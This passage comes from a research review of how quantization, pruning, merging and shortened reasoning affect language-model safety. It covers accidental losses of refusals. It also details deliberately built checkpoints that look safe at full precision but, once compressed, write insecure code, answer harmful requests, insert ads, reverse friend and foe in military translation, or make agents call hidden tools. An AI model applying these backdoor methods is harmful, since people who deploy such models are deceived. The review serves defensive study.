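Few hosts would choose 2 bits, but 8-bit caches are a standard option in vLLM. Qwen 2.5 7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with one 8-bit floating-point format and 7.1% with a more precise one. In a simulation with evenly spaced 8-bit levels, it lost only 0.2%. A floating-point format uses some of its bits to record a number's scale, which leaves fewer for its digits.

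### Models that kept refusing

Moderate quantization often leaves refusals intact. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) gave 313 forbidden requests to several models, four of them ordinary chat models, both at 16 bits and with their weights rounded to 4 bits.

| Model | Refusals, 16 bits | Refusals, 4 bits | Harmful answers, 16 bits | Harmful answers, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
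| Gemma 2 9B | 95.8% | 96.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 38.3% | 40.3% | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 70.6% | 72.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.4% | 78.9% | 6.7% | 5.4% |

All four models refused slightly more often after rounding. The increases are small enough to be chance, but they are evidence against any large drop in refusals. One of the four, Qwen3 4B, became more compliant under INT4 in Agnihotri and colleagues' tests. The two groups used different 4-bit methods, prompts and judges, so it is too early to generalize about how 4-bit rounding affects this model.

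Prosvirnin and colleagues suspect that the models' defenses weakened even though their behavior did not change. They use a model's internal activations to estimate which words it is ready to produce just before it starts to answer. They compare words about danger and words about compliance across harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alarming. The safety margin they calculate from these comparisons shrank after 4-bit rounding, by 0.044 to 0.088 in the three Qwen3 models and by 0.013 in Gemma. The margin is hard to interpret because polite refusals also contain helpful-sounding words, so a change in how a model phrases refusals could shift it. To show that the smaller margin matters, researchers would need to attack the models and find that the attacks succeed more easily after rounding.

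Rounding can even restore a little caution. The same study included a Qwen3 4B model whose weights had been edited to remove its tendency to refuse. At 4 bits, its internal separation of harmful from harmless requests improved, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 90.4% to 87.5%. The drop is slight, but it fits the explanation of failed unlearning, in which rounding partly erases a precise edit to the weights.

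### Possible causes

The best-supported explanation is that outliers in the cache push the quantization levels further apart, as an outlying weight does in a block. If one channel (one position in the stored vectors) ranges over 100 units, shared 4-bit levels are 100/15, or about 6.7, units apart. A channel that matters for refusals but ranges over only 2 units then loses almost all its information. With its own levels, it would have 15 steps across that range. Xu and colleagues found that giving each channel its own levels at the most sensitive layer prevented at least half of the lost refusals in every model they tested, and all of them in Gemma 2 9B.

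Changing the suspected cause also changed the outcome. Keeping the cache of Qwen 2.5 7B's first two layers at 16 bits and the rest at 4 bits reduced the loss of refusals from 90.3% to 1.9%. Protecting two layers chosen by a different criterion left it at 88.9%. The broader claim that safety information is 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable than other information is less certain, because it assumes that the directions responsible for refusals carry far less signal than average.

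The evidence is weaker for quantized weights. Kadadekar found that neurons linked to harmful prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was equally true of versions that kept refusing such prompts. The internal direction associated with refusing also stayed almost the same in every quantized version, whether or not refusals collapsed, so neither measurement could predict which versions were dangerous.

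Another possibility is that rounding flips decisions that were already close, as in the toy model with a refusal threshold. Rath and Maliakkal cite a study of ten models by Hua and colleagues that identified uncertainty as a driver of changed answers. In their own tests, models often gave the same answer five times before rounding and the opposite one afterwards. Those decisions could still have been close despite the apparent consistency, because Rath and Maliakkal sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which turns a 70 to 30 split in probability between two answers into about 94 to 6.

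Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, suggest that safety training itself leaves a sharp boundary, so that a small movement of the weights in many directions takes a model from refusal to compliance. They measure fragility as the average rise in the safety training loss when random noise disturbs the weights:

fragility = average of *f*(*w* + *ρv*) − *f*(*w*),

where *f* is the loss, *v* is random noise and *ρ* sets its size. Their proposed remedy is a short extra stage of training that evaluates the loss at disturbed weights, which favors solutions that tolerate disturbance. If they are right, rounding is harmful only because it is one more source of noise. A direct test would compare a quantized model with one that received random noise of the same size.

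### Pruning and shorter reasoning

Pruning carries similar risks, though the evidence is older. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 finding by Hong and colleagues that pruning often damaged safety more than quantization did. In earlier work that Rath and Maliakkal review, pruned models sometimes produced less toxic text, probably because they wrote worse text in general, while treating some social groups less fairly.

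Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and developers retrain or adjust them to write less. Zeng and colleagues studied how this affects safety. On 400 harmful requests, Qwen3-8B responded safely 68.8% of the time. After retraining with L1, a method that rewards shorter reasoning, it did so 58.8% or 58.0% of the time, depending on the variant. It also completed more harmful tasks as an agent (61.7% or 61.3%, up from 55.5%). Its score on a multilingual exam rose by one to two points, so a developer who checked only that score would have seen an improvement.

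Other methods did less damage or none. TokenSkip, which removes less important words from the reasoning, lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of safe responses to 65.3%. Training a DeepSeek model of the same size on preferred short answers raised its rate from 71.5% to 82.2%.

Zeng and colleagues conjecture that retraining may overwrite earlier safety training, or that shorter reasoning may leave less room to notice that a request is harmful. Their measurements do not fit the second conjecture well, and the method of shortening seems to matter more than the length. TokenSkip lost far less safety than L1-Exact, though its outputs on the harmful requests were shorter (500 tokens against 553). Telling Qwen3-8B to be concise lowered its share of safe responses to 63.0%, even though its outputs on these requests grew from 682 tokens to 880. When the DeepSeek model's weights were averaged with another model's,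 its outputs shrank from 1,378 tokens to 224 and its share of safe responses rose to 75.2%.

### Repairs and their limits

The simplest repair for a rounded cache is to use a little more memory where the model is sensitive. Protecting two layers of Qwen 2.5 7B used 7% more cache memory than plain 4-bit rounding. For most other models, Xu and colleagues gave each group of 64 channels its own levels, which used about 3% more memory. This reduced Gemma 2 9B's loss of refusals at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.7%, but Mistral 7B's loss at 4 bits only fell from 15.2% to 7.3%. Phi-3.5-mini needed 15 protected layers and 47% more memory to recover 84% of its lost refusals. A host must therefore diagnose each model separately, which takes about 35 minutes on a GPU.

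Alignment-aware quantization builds safety into the choice of rounding. Standard methods try to keep the quantized model's outputs close to the original's. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, also push the outputs away from those of the pre-trained model, the version from before safety training. In simplified form, their method minimizes

*D*(chat model, quantized model) − 0.75 × *D*(pre-trained model, quantized model),

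where *D* measures how much two models' predictions of the next token differ. The second term covers only the 500 tokens on which the chat model and the pre-trained model disagree most. Without this restriction, a strong push can ruin the model's language.

Wee and colleagues rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits, which is harsher than rounding weights alone. On a multiple-choice safety test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.6 at full precision, 57.5 with the best existing method and 60.1 with theirs, which recovered about half the loss. Qwen2 7B scored 69.4 at full precision, and their method raised its score after rounding by only 0.3 points, from 66.5 to 66.8. The Llama result may also overstate the method's benefit, because the setting of 0.75 scored best among the five they compared on that same model and test. The other four scored between 58.1 and 59.0. The method also requires the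 pre-trained model, which some developers do not release.

Further training on a customer's data can weaken a model's refusals, especially if the data contains harmful examples. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses quantization to repair this damage. It adjusts the rounding so that the model's activations for harmful requests move away from those for harmless requests, which stay nearly unchanged. After training on data with 10% harmful examples, Llama 2 7B had a harmful score of 44.2%, which Q-realign reduced to 8.7%. Accuracy on a general exam fell from 48.3% to 47.8%.

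These results do not show that Q-realign would prevent the losses that quantization itself causes. Tan and colleagues round to 8 bits by default, where such losses are usually small, and their largest model has 9 billion weights. Their main tables report the harmful score and task accuracy, so a model that had begun to refuse harmless requests could still appear successful.

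## Models built to misbehave once quantized

The weakened refusals in ordinary compressed models were accidental, but someone who prepares the original weights can cause such a change on purpose and choose which behavior will appear. Because many full-precision models round to the same quantized one, an attacker can publish a harmless checkpoint that shares its quantized form with a harmful model. Anyone who quantizes the checkpoint gets the harmful model, even if they tested it first and found nothing wrong.

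### From image classifiers to chatbots

*Qu-ANTI-zation* (Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the attack before today's chatbots existed, using image classifiers that failed only after quantization. One network classified 93.2% of test images correctly at 32 bits but only 10.0% at 8 bits, no better than guessing among ten classes. An untampered network of the same design scored 93.6% at both precisions. A subtler version still recognized most normal images after quantization but assigned images with a small white square in the corner to a class the attacker had chosen. In three networks, this backdoor worked 9 to 29% of the time at 32 bits and 96 to 100% at 4 bits. Cruder tampering, such as adding random noise to the weights, produced gaps of at most 13 points between precisions, so gaps as large as those from the attack are unlikely to arise by chance.

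Egashira and colleagues extended the attack to language models in 2024. Besides the model that wrote insecure code, they built a version of Gemma 2B that mentioned McDonald's in 0.13% of its answers at full precision and in 74.7% at 4 bits. Another version refused 0.73% of harmless requests before quantization and 39.1% after. Each checkpoint misbehaved in three quantized formats, one 8-bit and two 4-bit.

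A tampered checkpoint can look more secure than the original when both are tested at full precision. Microsoft's Phi-2 wrote secure code 78.2% of the time at full precision before the attack. The tampered checkpoint did so 98.0% of the time at full precision, but only 18.5% of the time at 8 bits.

These first attacks worked on formats whose rounding cells are easy to calculate. GGUF conversion software searches for the spacing of levels that best fits a whole block of weights, so each weight's cell depends on its neighbors and an attacker cannot calculate it exactly. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) found that an approximation is enough for the attack to work. They tampered with one Llama 3.1 8B checkpoint to target nine GGUF formats with 2 to 6 bits. At full precision, the tampered model wrote secure code 100% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the untampered model.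 In the nine formats, it wrote secure code 11 to 44% of the time.

The same study included an attack on refusals. The original Llama 3.2 3B gave harmful answers to 10.3% of a set of jailbreak prompts. The tampered checkpoint gave harmful answers to none of them at full precision, but to 75.0% in Q4_K_M, the 4-bit format that barely changed refusals in Kadadekar's untampered models. Its score on a general exam was 61.3% before quantization and 61.2% after, so a quality check would have missed the tampering. Later attacks based on the same principle are stronger. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of up to 92.4% for inserting advertisements and 97.7% for drawing out harmful answers.

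### Two models with one quantized form

Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, state the underlying principle as a proposition. For a model *M* and a quantizer *Q*, they consider all full-precision models with the same quantized form:

*E*(*M*) = all *M*′ for which *Q*(*M*′) = *Q*(*M*).

When the quantization levels are evenly spaced, this set is a box with one dimension per weight. Its length in each dimension is the size of that weight's rounding cell, the range of values that round to the same level. The claim is that the box contains two models that behave differently.

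The proof involves changing only one weight. It starts with any input and a weight that affects at least one of the model's output scores on that input and has some room to move within its cell. Moving this weight within its cell while holding all the others fixed changes the score, but the weight still rounds to the same level. The models before and after the move therefore have identical quantized forms but different outputs. If the model's two leading answers were close enough before the move, the move also changes which one the model gives.

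The toy model with the refusal threshold showed such a reversal. Some of the weight pairs that round to 0.3 and 0.3 make it refuse the request, and others make it comply. All of these pairs produce the same quantized model, which gives only one response, so it must behave differently from some of the originals.

The proposition is weak on its own, because a tiny change in one score satisfies it and it would hold for almost any network and quantizer. It does rule out a general guarantee that test results at full precision carry over to the quantized model. Experiments are needed to determine whether the cells leave enough room to hide a harmful behavior.

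### A translator that swaps friend and foe

Dardini and colleagues imagined an army that approves a translation model at full precision and then quantizes it for a handheld device. They tampered with two of Meta's translation models, NLLB-200 (1.3 billion weights) and M2M100 (1.2 billion), so that the models would swap friend and foe after quantization. The task was to translate 1,000 invented military radio messages from English into Ukrainian. In one of the paper's examples, a message describing a target as "allied, hold fire" becomes one describing it as an enemy.

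The table gives the share of friend-or-foe terms that each model reversed. BLEU measures how much translations of general text overlap with reference translations, on a scale from 0 to 100. NF4 is a common 4-bit format.

| Model | Precision | Terms reversed | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | 16 bits | 0.00% | 22.87 |
| NLLB-200 | 8 bits | 55.96% | 17.32 |
| NLLB-200 | 4 bits (NF4) | 82.27% | 17.17 |
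| M2M100 | 16 bits | 0.00% | 33.42 |
| M2M100 | 8 bits | 83.32% | 27.13 |
| M2M100 | 4 bits (NF4) | 85.02% | 31.30 |

The zeros are the most important result because they come from a test for this specific error. An evaluator who suspected the swap and checked for it at 16 bits would still have approved both models.

It is less clear whether the tampered models would pass an ordinary quality check. The paper mentions a loss of 5 to 6 BLEU points at full precision, but it gives no scores for the untampered models, and its results show losses of that size only when the 16-bit models are quantized. An army that measured quality after quantization might notice such a drop, but it would be less likely to notice the one in M2M100 at 4 bits, which lost only 2.1 points while reversing 85% of the terms.

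The task was also easier than handling real radio traffic would be. A language model wrote the training and test messages from the same kinds of templates, so the wording is more regular than soldiers' speech. Dardini and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the small differences between 8 and 4 bits may be due to chance.

In a second experiment, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B summarized political texts, and another model rated the summaries' slant from 0 (left) to 1 (right). Quantization moved the ratings to the right by 0.22 to 0.33. But the attackers had used left-leaning text to hide the right-leaning behavior at full precision, and the study reports only the change in ratings. The full-precision models may therefore have leaned far enough left to fail a test of neutrality.

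### When the attacker has to guess

An attacker inside the supply chain, such as a vendor or a contractor who builds the final system, may know which quantizer the customer will use, but an outsider who uploads a model to a public site has to guess. Dardini and colleagues tested how a wrong guess affects the attack by preparing models for 8-bit rounding and then quantizing them in other ways.

NLLB-200 reversed 84.0% of the terms with the intended 8-bit method, 46.3% with NF4, and only 5.1% with FP4, another 4-bit format. M2M100 fell from 86.4% to about 6% with either 4-bit format. Whether the attack survives therefore depends on where a format places its levels and how the particular model responds, not just on the number of bits. The paper also lists results for INT4, but they match those for FP4 to three digits in all four models, so the two labels may refer to the same setting. The paper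 does not explain why NLLB-200 reversed 84.0% of the terms at 8 bits here but 56.0% in the main experiment.

For the political models, a simple ratio would have been misleading. The attack strength *m* is above 1 when a model favors the right-leaning text and below 1 when it does not. Llama scored 1.288 at 8 bits and 0.877 with NF4. Dividing the second by the first suggests that 68% of the attack survived, although the slant had disappeared. Dardini and colleagues therefore count only the part above 1:

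persistence = max(0, *m*(new format) − 1) / (*m*(intended format) − 1).

This gives zero for both Llama and Gemma with NF4.

These results probably understate what an outsider can do, because an outsider can prepare for several formats at once, as both studies by Egashira and colleagues did. Preparing for nine GGUF formats did weaken the attack in some of them. In Q4_K_M, Llama 3.1 8B wrote secure code 36.1% of the time, compared with 20.0% when that format was the only target. But 36.1% is still far below the 99.9 to 100% that a tester would have seen at full precision.

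### One checkpoint at two precisions

An agent, a model that can call software tools, can do damage directly, whereas harmful text usually needs a reader to act on it. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) tested six models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights as agents. They trained the models to make unwanted tool calls, insert a marker into otherwise correct calls, or recommend a particular travel company when a trigger phrase appeared. None of these behaviors appeared at 16 bits. In the most vulnerable of three quantized formats, the attacks succeeded 76 to 100% of the time.

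Liu and Yan's clearest demonstration uses one checkpoint with 9 billion weights. They ran it on two servers that loaded the same files and received the same prompts. One server kept the weights at 16 bits, and the other rounded them to NF4 while loading. The agent had a few ordinary tools and one named "diagnostic_trace_submit", which looked like a routine reporting function but was the target of the attack.

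In one test, a user asked for the return on $1,000 invested at 5% interest for five years. The 16-bit agent called the investment calculator and stopped. The 4-bit agent made the same call, then called the reporting tool nine times with invented identifiers. In a real system, such calls could send data to an attacker. Liu and Yan ran four tests ten times each, with and without the trigger phrase in either the user's message or a web search result. The 4-bit agent called the reporting tool in every run, and the 16-bit agent never did.

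The forty runs provide less evidence than forty independent runs would, because Liu and Yan set the sampling temperature to 0. At that setting a model chooses its most likely token at each step, so the ten repetitions of each test are nearly identical. Four tests with one checkpoint are still enough to show that a loading option can change what an agent does.

The unwanted calls also occurred without the trigger phrase, although in the paper's main benchmark the same checkpoint never called the reporting tool on ordinary prompts. Liu and Yan explain that the tool lists supplied with those prompts did not include the reporting tool, whereas a company would probably offer its agent every tool it has. In another of their experiments with a 9-billion-weight model, there were no unwanted calls in 30 runs without the trigger, so it remains unclear how much the trigger matters.

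### Defenses

The simplest defense is to test the quantized model that will serve users. Dardini and colleagues point out that this would have exposed the behavior in every one of their experiments, but they knew what to look for. Liu and Yan suggest running the same prompts at each precision and investigating any difference, which requires less foresight. Quantization also changes many answers in models that weren't built to misbehave, so a tester would have to sort through many harmless differences. This comparison could also miss a behavior that needs both quantization and a secret phrase.

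Inspecting the weights is less promising. Liu and Yan found that 1.9% of weights lay near the edges of their quantization cells in both an attacked model and its clean original, although an attack might be expected to raise that share. Several other statistics also matched almost exactly.

Some quantizers resist particular attacks. GPTQ passes each weight's rounding error on to weights it has not yet rounded, so a weight's final level depends on its neighbors. Liu and Yan's attack, which they had not designed for calibrated methods, succeeded 87% of the time with AWQ and never with GPTQ. But GPTQ is not a dependable defense. In the GGUF study, Egashira and colleagues' attack lowered a small model's rate of secure code from 96.0% at full precision to 42.6% after GPTQ quantization. GPTQ also caused some of the largest accidental losses of refusals in Kadadekar's tests.

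A defender can also add random noise to the weights before quantization. The noise makes some weights round to different values, so the quantized model is no longer exactly the one the attacker prepared. With a suitable amount of noise, the attacked Phi-2 wrote secure code 97.5% of the time at 8 bits instead of 18.5%, with no loss of programming ability. With ten times as much, its score on a programming test fell from 43.6% to 13.8%. With a tenth as much, it wrote secure code only 32.6% of the time. The right amount also varies between models: Llama 3.1 8B needed a tenth as much noise as Qwen 2.5 3B and began to lose ability at the level that worked for Qwen. A defender who does not know what the attack does has no obvious way to find the right amount.

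Retraining was the best defense for Hong and colleagues' image classifiers. A backdoor that survived random noise disappeared after they retrained the whole network on a small part of its original data. When they retrained only the last layer for a new task, the damage remained. Few people who download a language model have its training data, and many quantize the model because they lack the computing power that retraining would take.

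Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, propose a repair that needs neither retraining nor knowledge of the attack. They run the quantized model on 50 harmless prompts and record the input *x* that reaches each layer. They then give this input to both the full-precision layer *F* and the quantized layer *Q*. Because the input is the same, the difference *F*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*) is the error that this layer's own rounding introduces, without the errors of earlier layers. Across many inputs, the largest errors lie along a few directions. ReQOR restores the full-precision result along those directions:

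repaired layer = *Q*(*x*) + *P*(*F*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)),

where *P* keeps the chosen directions and discards the rest. The user runs the quantized model with a small added component that makes this correction.

The main tests covered four models of 1.5 to 3 billion weights, three attacks, three harmful behaviors and three quantized formats. In Song and colleagues' attack on Qwen 2.5 3B, the quantized model complied with 88.2% of harmful requests. Restoring every observed direction with ReQOR reduced this to 0%, and restoring 32 per layer reduced it to 2.4%. The full repair raised average memory use from 2.81 to 4.90 gibibytes, losing much of the memory saved by quantization, while the 32-per-layer repair raised it only to 2.90.

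ReQOR was not always the best defense. Song and colleagues' attack made a quantized Qwen 2.5 1.5B refuse 39.6% of harmless requests. ReQOR's full repair reduced this to 11.3%, while QuantGuard, which adjusts which way each weight rounds, reduced it to 1.3%. ReQOR was far more effective than the other defenses against a different kind of attack, which plants a few very large weights. These spread the quantization levels so far apart that other weights round to zero. This attack succeeded 68.2% of the time without a defense, 69.4% with QuantGuard, 58.7% with noise and 0.3% with ReQOR's full repair.

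ReQOR assumes that the defender has the full-precision checkpoint and that this checkpoint behaves well. Someone who downloads only a GGUF file cannot use the method, and the repair would restore any fault in the original. The tests also did not include GGUF formats. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attacks designed to evade ReQOR, for example by keeping the errors that reveal the attack small on harmless prompts. A behavior triggered only by a rare phrase might evade it in the same way.

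### How practical the attack is

An attacker who wants people to run a harmful quantized model could upload one directly. This takes less skill than building a harmless original that becomes harmful when quantized, and many users download quantized files without running the original. The direct method works just as well if nobody inspects either version, and both methods fail if somebody inspects the quantized version thoroughly.

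The added complexity of this attack is useful when people inspect the original model but trust its quantized copies. The original passes its tests and may rank well on public leaderboards. The quantized file is a genuine conversion, so a suspicious user who repeats the conversion with the same software gets the same harmful model. That check would detect a simpler attack, in which someone passes off a harmful file as a quantized copy of a harmless checkpoint.

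The person who uploads the harmful file may not know it is harmful. Volunteers make many of the GGUF files that people download, so an attacker who publishes a popular original model can rely on well-regarded uploaders to quantize it and spread the harmful versions under their own names.

The attacker still has to persuade people to use the original, which is hard for an unknown uploader competing with famous developers. A vendor or contractor who supplies the model directly does not have this problem and is more likely to know the customer's quantizer. It is also uncertain how well the attack works on the largest models, because the language models in these experiments had at most 9 billion weights, whereas GLM-5.2 has about 743 billion.

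None of these studies reports a case outside research. Liu and Yan say they do not claim that any public checkpoint contains such a backdoor, and Dardini and colleagues did not measure how common the attack is. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried the attack. To find a case, someone would have to compare a model's behavior before and after quantization, and in 2024 Egashira and colleagues wrote that popular sites such as Hugging Face entirely lacked thorough evaluation of this kind.

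## Models that misbehave after pruning, merging or further training

Researchers have built models that behave well as released but misbehave once a user prunes them, merges them with another model or trains them further. The user has more to decide here than with quantization, including how much to prune, which model to merge with and what data to train on. An attacker cannot know those decisions in advance, so the danger depends largely on how many of them still trigger the hidden behavior.

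### Pruning as a cure and as a trigger

Researchers first studied pruning as a defense. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tested it on three networks that misread any input containing a planted trigger: sunglasses for face recognition, a noise pattern for speech and a sticky note for traffic signs. The neurons that reacted to the triggers were mostly inactive on normal inputs, so removing the least active neurons weakened the backdoors. The backdoors' success rates fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for signs, while accuracy on normal inputs dropped by about 4%.

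The same paper showed that an attacker could respond by putting the backdoor into neurons that normal inputs also use, and leaving the inactive ones as decoys for the defender to remove. In a face recognition network built this way, pruning stopped the backdoor only after accuracy on normal inputs had dropped below 23%. Liu and colleagues therefore recommended pruning followed by further training on clean data. This combination reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0% for faces and at most 2% for speech, but the rate for traffic signs was still 29 to 37%.

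In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) built language models that behave normally until pruning makes them harmful. They put the harmful behavior in weights that pruning usually keeps, and a correction that masks it in weights that pruning usually removes.

In a toy example, a model refuses a request when its weights sum to more than 0.62. Weights of 0.60 and 0.05 sum to 0.65, so it refuses. Pruning the smaller weight leaves 0.60, so it complies.

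The attacker has to guess which weights the user will remove, but all pruning methods look for weights that contribute little, so their rankings largely agree. Egashira and colleagues tested the three methods built into vLLM. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda also considers how strongly calibration data activates each weight's input, and SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones. In most cases, the user's pruning removed more than 99% of the masking weights.

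The table shows how often three tampered models gave harmful answers, in percent, with the untampered model's figure in parentheses. The percentages in the headings are the shares of weights removed.

| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude, 20% | Wanda, 50% | SparseGPT, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.3 (7.7) | 95.7 (8.0) | 93.0 (22.0) | 86.7 (17.3) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0 (7.3) | 92.3 (9.0) | 92.3 (16.3) | 36.0 (14.3) |
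| OLMo 2 7B | 3.0 (3.0) | 94.3 (2.7) | 80.7 (3.7) | 89.3 (5.0) |

Before pruning, the tampered Llama looked safer than the original. Other versions of these models refused up to 98.7% of harmless requests after pruning, or mentioned McDonald's in up to 99.5% of their answers. The attack was weakest with SparseGPT, probably because SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights, which partly reverses the effect of removing the others. When SparseGPT removed two of every four neighboring weights, the tampered Llama gave harmful answers 19.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for the untampered one.

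One defense, using harmful requests with refusals as the calibration data, also worked best with SparseGPT. It reduced the tampered models' rate of harmful answers after pruning to between 0.1% and 3.7%, but average benchmark scores dropped by more than three points. With Wanda, the same data made little difference, and the rate stayed between 87% and 93%.

Further training of a pruned Qwen on general instructions did not reduce its harmful answers. Mixing in examples of refusals brought them close to zero within five training steps, but a user would have to know what was wrong with the model to choose the right examples.

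### Merging models that look harmless

Merging lets an attacker spread a behavior across several files. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) found that one backdoored component is enough to compromise a merged image model. A careful user might catch that component by testing it, but *From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can backdoor a merged model using components that each look harmless alone.

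Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, applied this idea to the refusals of language models. Suppose an attacker changes the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ of two models by *d*₁ and *d*₂. Averaging the changed models gives

(*w*₁ + *w*₂)/2 + (*d*₁ + *d*₂)/2.

An attacker can tamper with two models so that neither change disables refusals by itself, but merging the models averages the changes and does disable them. Merged pairs of tampered models gave harmful answers to 71.9 to 85.4% of harmful requests, compared with 1.9 to 24.0% for merged pairs of untampered models.

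The paper describes the tampered models as about as safe as the originals before merging, but its results support this only for the Mistral pair. Tampering raised the rate of harmful answers from 3.1% to 26.3% in a Llama 2 chat model and from 1.0% to 23.3% in a Llama 3 one. Anyone who compared these models with the originals would notice the increase. Li and colleagues also searched for the merging settings that produced the most harmful answers, so a typical user's merge might produce fewer. The victim also has to merge the attacker's two models with each other, which limits the attack unless the attacker can make them seem an obvious pair to merge.

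### One model and thirteen transformations

In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) prepared a single checkpoint to misbehave after quantization, pruning or merging, so an attacker no longer needs a second tampered model or has to guess what the user will do. They did this for four models with about 4 to 8 billion weights and for three behaviors: answering harmful requests, mentioning McDonald's, and replying in Chinese when a prompt contains a secret phrase. They applied five quantization, five pruning and three merging methods to each checkpoint, which gave 156 combinations of model, behavior and transformation.

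The planted behavior appeared in at least 20% of answers in 137 of the 156 combinations. This threshold is fairly low, but the rate was 50% or more in about two thirds of the combinations. The most reliable triggers were the 4-bit format FP4, magnitude pruning, and task arithmetic, a simple form of merging that combines the models' differences from a shared base. Each worked at least 89% of the time for every model and behavior. Removing whole layers was much less reliable and made the models mention McDonald's only 4 to 36% of the time.

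Before any transformation, the two models in the main results showed the planted behavior at most 6% of the time. The highest rate for the other two models was 13%, for harmful answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, but the untampered Qwen gave harmful answers 11% of the time.

Some of the 137 successes are less impressive than they look. Ordinary compression can weaken refusals, and Zhan and colleagues do not report how often untampered models gave harmful answers after the same transformations, so the attack may not account for all of Phi-4-mini's 21% in the GGUF format Q4_K_M. The secret phrase also made little difference in some cases. After quantization with AWQ, the same model replied in Chinese to 54% of prompts with the phrase and 45% of prompts without it, so an ordinary test would quickly expose the behavior.

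Tampering also lowered some benchmark scores. The Llama 3.1 8B prepared to give harmful answers scored 51.8 on a programming test before any transformation, compared with 63.4 for the original model. Average benchmark scores fell only slightly for the versions that mentioned McDonald's.

### Why one attack reaches so many methods

Earlier attacks relied on details of a single method, such as the edges of rounding cells or the ranking of weights for pruning. Zhan and colleagues treat every transformation as a small disturbance of the weights:

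*T*(*w*) ≈ *w* + *δ*.

For quantization, *δ* is the rounding error, which looks much like random noise. For pruning, *δ* cancels the removed weights, which are mostly the smallest ones. For merging, let *w*₀ be the shared base model, *w*₀ + *d*₁ the tampered model and *w*₀ + *d*₂ the user's other model. If the tampered model makes up a share *α* of the result, the merged weights are

*w*₀ + *αd*₁ + (1 − *α*)*d*₂,

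so merging has moved the tampered model by

*δ* = (1 − *α*)(*d*₂ − *d*₁).

The attacker looks for weights *w* such that the model behaves well at *w* but misbehaves at *w* + *δ* for many different disturbances *δ*. The model then behaves well only in a small region around the released checkpoint, and a user can leave that region without knowing it exists. Unlearning that fails after rounding may be fragile in the same way.

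This helps explain why the attack also works with compression methods it was not prepared for. Zhan and colleagues applied six other methods to the Llama that mentions McDonald's. Three replace large weight matrices with products of smaller ones, one stores the model's difference from its base at a single bit per weight, and one deletes rows and columns. With these five, the model mentioned McDonald's in 96 to 99% of its answers. With the sixth, LLM-Pruner, which removes groups of connected weights, it did so in only 15%.

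But not every disturbance triggers the behavior. When Zhan and colleagues prepared a model only for rounding noise, it mentioned McDonald's in 83% of answers after 4-bit rounding and in none after Wanda or merging. Models prepared only for the removal of small weights, or only for merging, were just as specific. The direction of a disturbance therefore matters as well as its size, and the combined attack probably works so widely because it covered several quite different directions. The tests of untargeted methods used one model and one behavior, so it is too early to say how far this extends.

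### How much the settings matter

Even within a method that the attack targets, the outcome can depend on an option that few people would think to record. The table shows how often the same tampered Llama 3.1 8B mentioned McDonald's under different settings. C4, WikiText, Dolly and the Pile are public text datasets.

| Method | What varied | Setting and share of answers affected |
|---|---|---|
| NF4 (4 bits) | Weights per block | 32: 97%; 64: 97%; 128: 98%; 256: 98% |
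| GPTQ | Bits per weight | 2: 59%; 3: 99%; 4: 16%; 8: 3% |
| GPTQ at 4 bits | Calibration data | C4: 16%; WikiText: 94%; Dolly: 82%; Pile: 95% |
| Wanda | Share of weights removed | 10%: 2%; 20%: 47%; 30%: 98%; 50%: 98% |
| Wanda at 20% | Calibration data | C4: 47%; WikiText: 27%; Dolly: 38%; Pile: 65% |
| Task arithmetic | Share *α* of the tampered model | 0.2: 100%; 0.4: 100%; 0.6: 77%; 0.8: 61% |
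| Task arithmetic | Partner model | four public Llama models: 90 to 99% |

Most of the results fit the idea of a small safe region. Rounding to 8 bits or removing 10% of the weights seems to leave the model inside it, and stronger compression pushes the model out. The drop at 2 bits may have a different cause, since such coarse rounding probably damages the planted behavior along with everything else.

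In merging, the behavior is strongest when the tampered model makes up only a fifth of the mixture, although a cautious user might expect a smaller share to be safer. This is because the disturbance *δ* is proportional to 1 − *α*, where *α* is the tampered model's share, so it is four times as large at a share of 0.2 as at 0.8.

Calibration data is the hardest setting to guard against. Two people could both accurately report that they rounded this checkpoint to 4 bits with GPTQ, but get the planted behavior in 16% and 95% of answers because they used different calibration data. A tester would probably still notice 16%, since an untampered Llama never mentioned McDonald's. But a tester who pruned 10% of the weights with Wanda would see the behavior in only 2% of answers, and might approve a model that misbehaves almost every time when 30% of the weights are pruned.

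A low success rate in one setting is also weak evidence about how a different version of the attack will perform. When Zhan and colleagues started from a model that already contained a few very large weights, the success rate with 4-bit GPTQ and C4 rose from 17% to 94%, while the rate with merging fell from 100% to 43%.

### Further training as a trigger

Many users fine-tune open-weight models, or train them further on their own data. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even in an untampered model, so a fair test of an attack has to compare tampered and untampered models after the same training. *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for models prepared to misbehave after fine-tuning.

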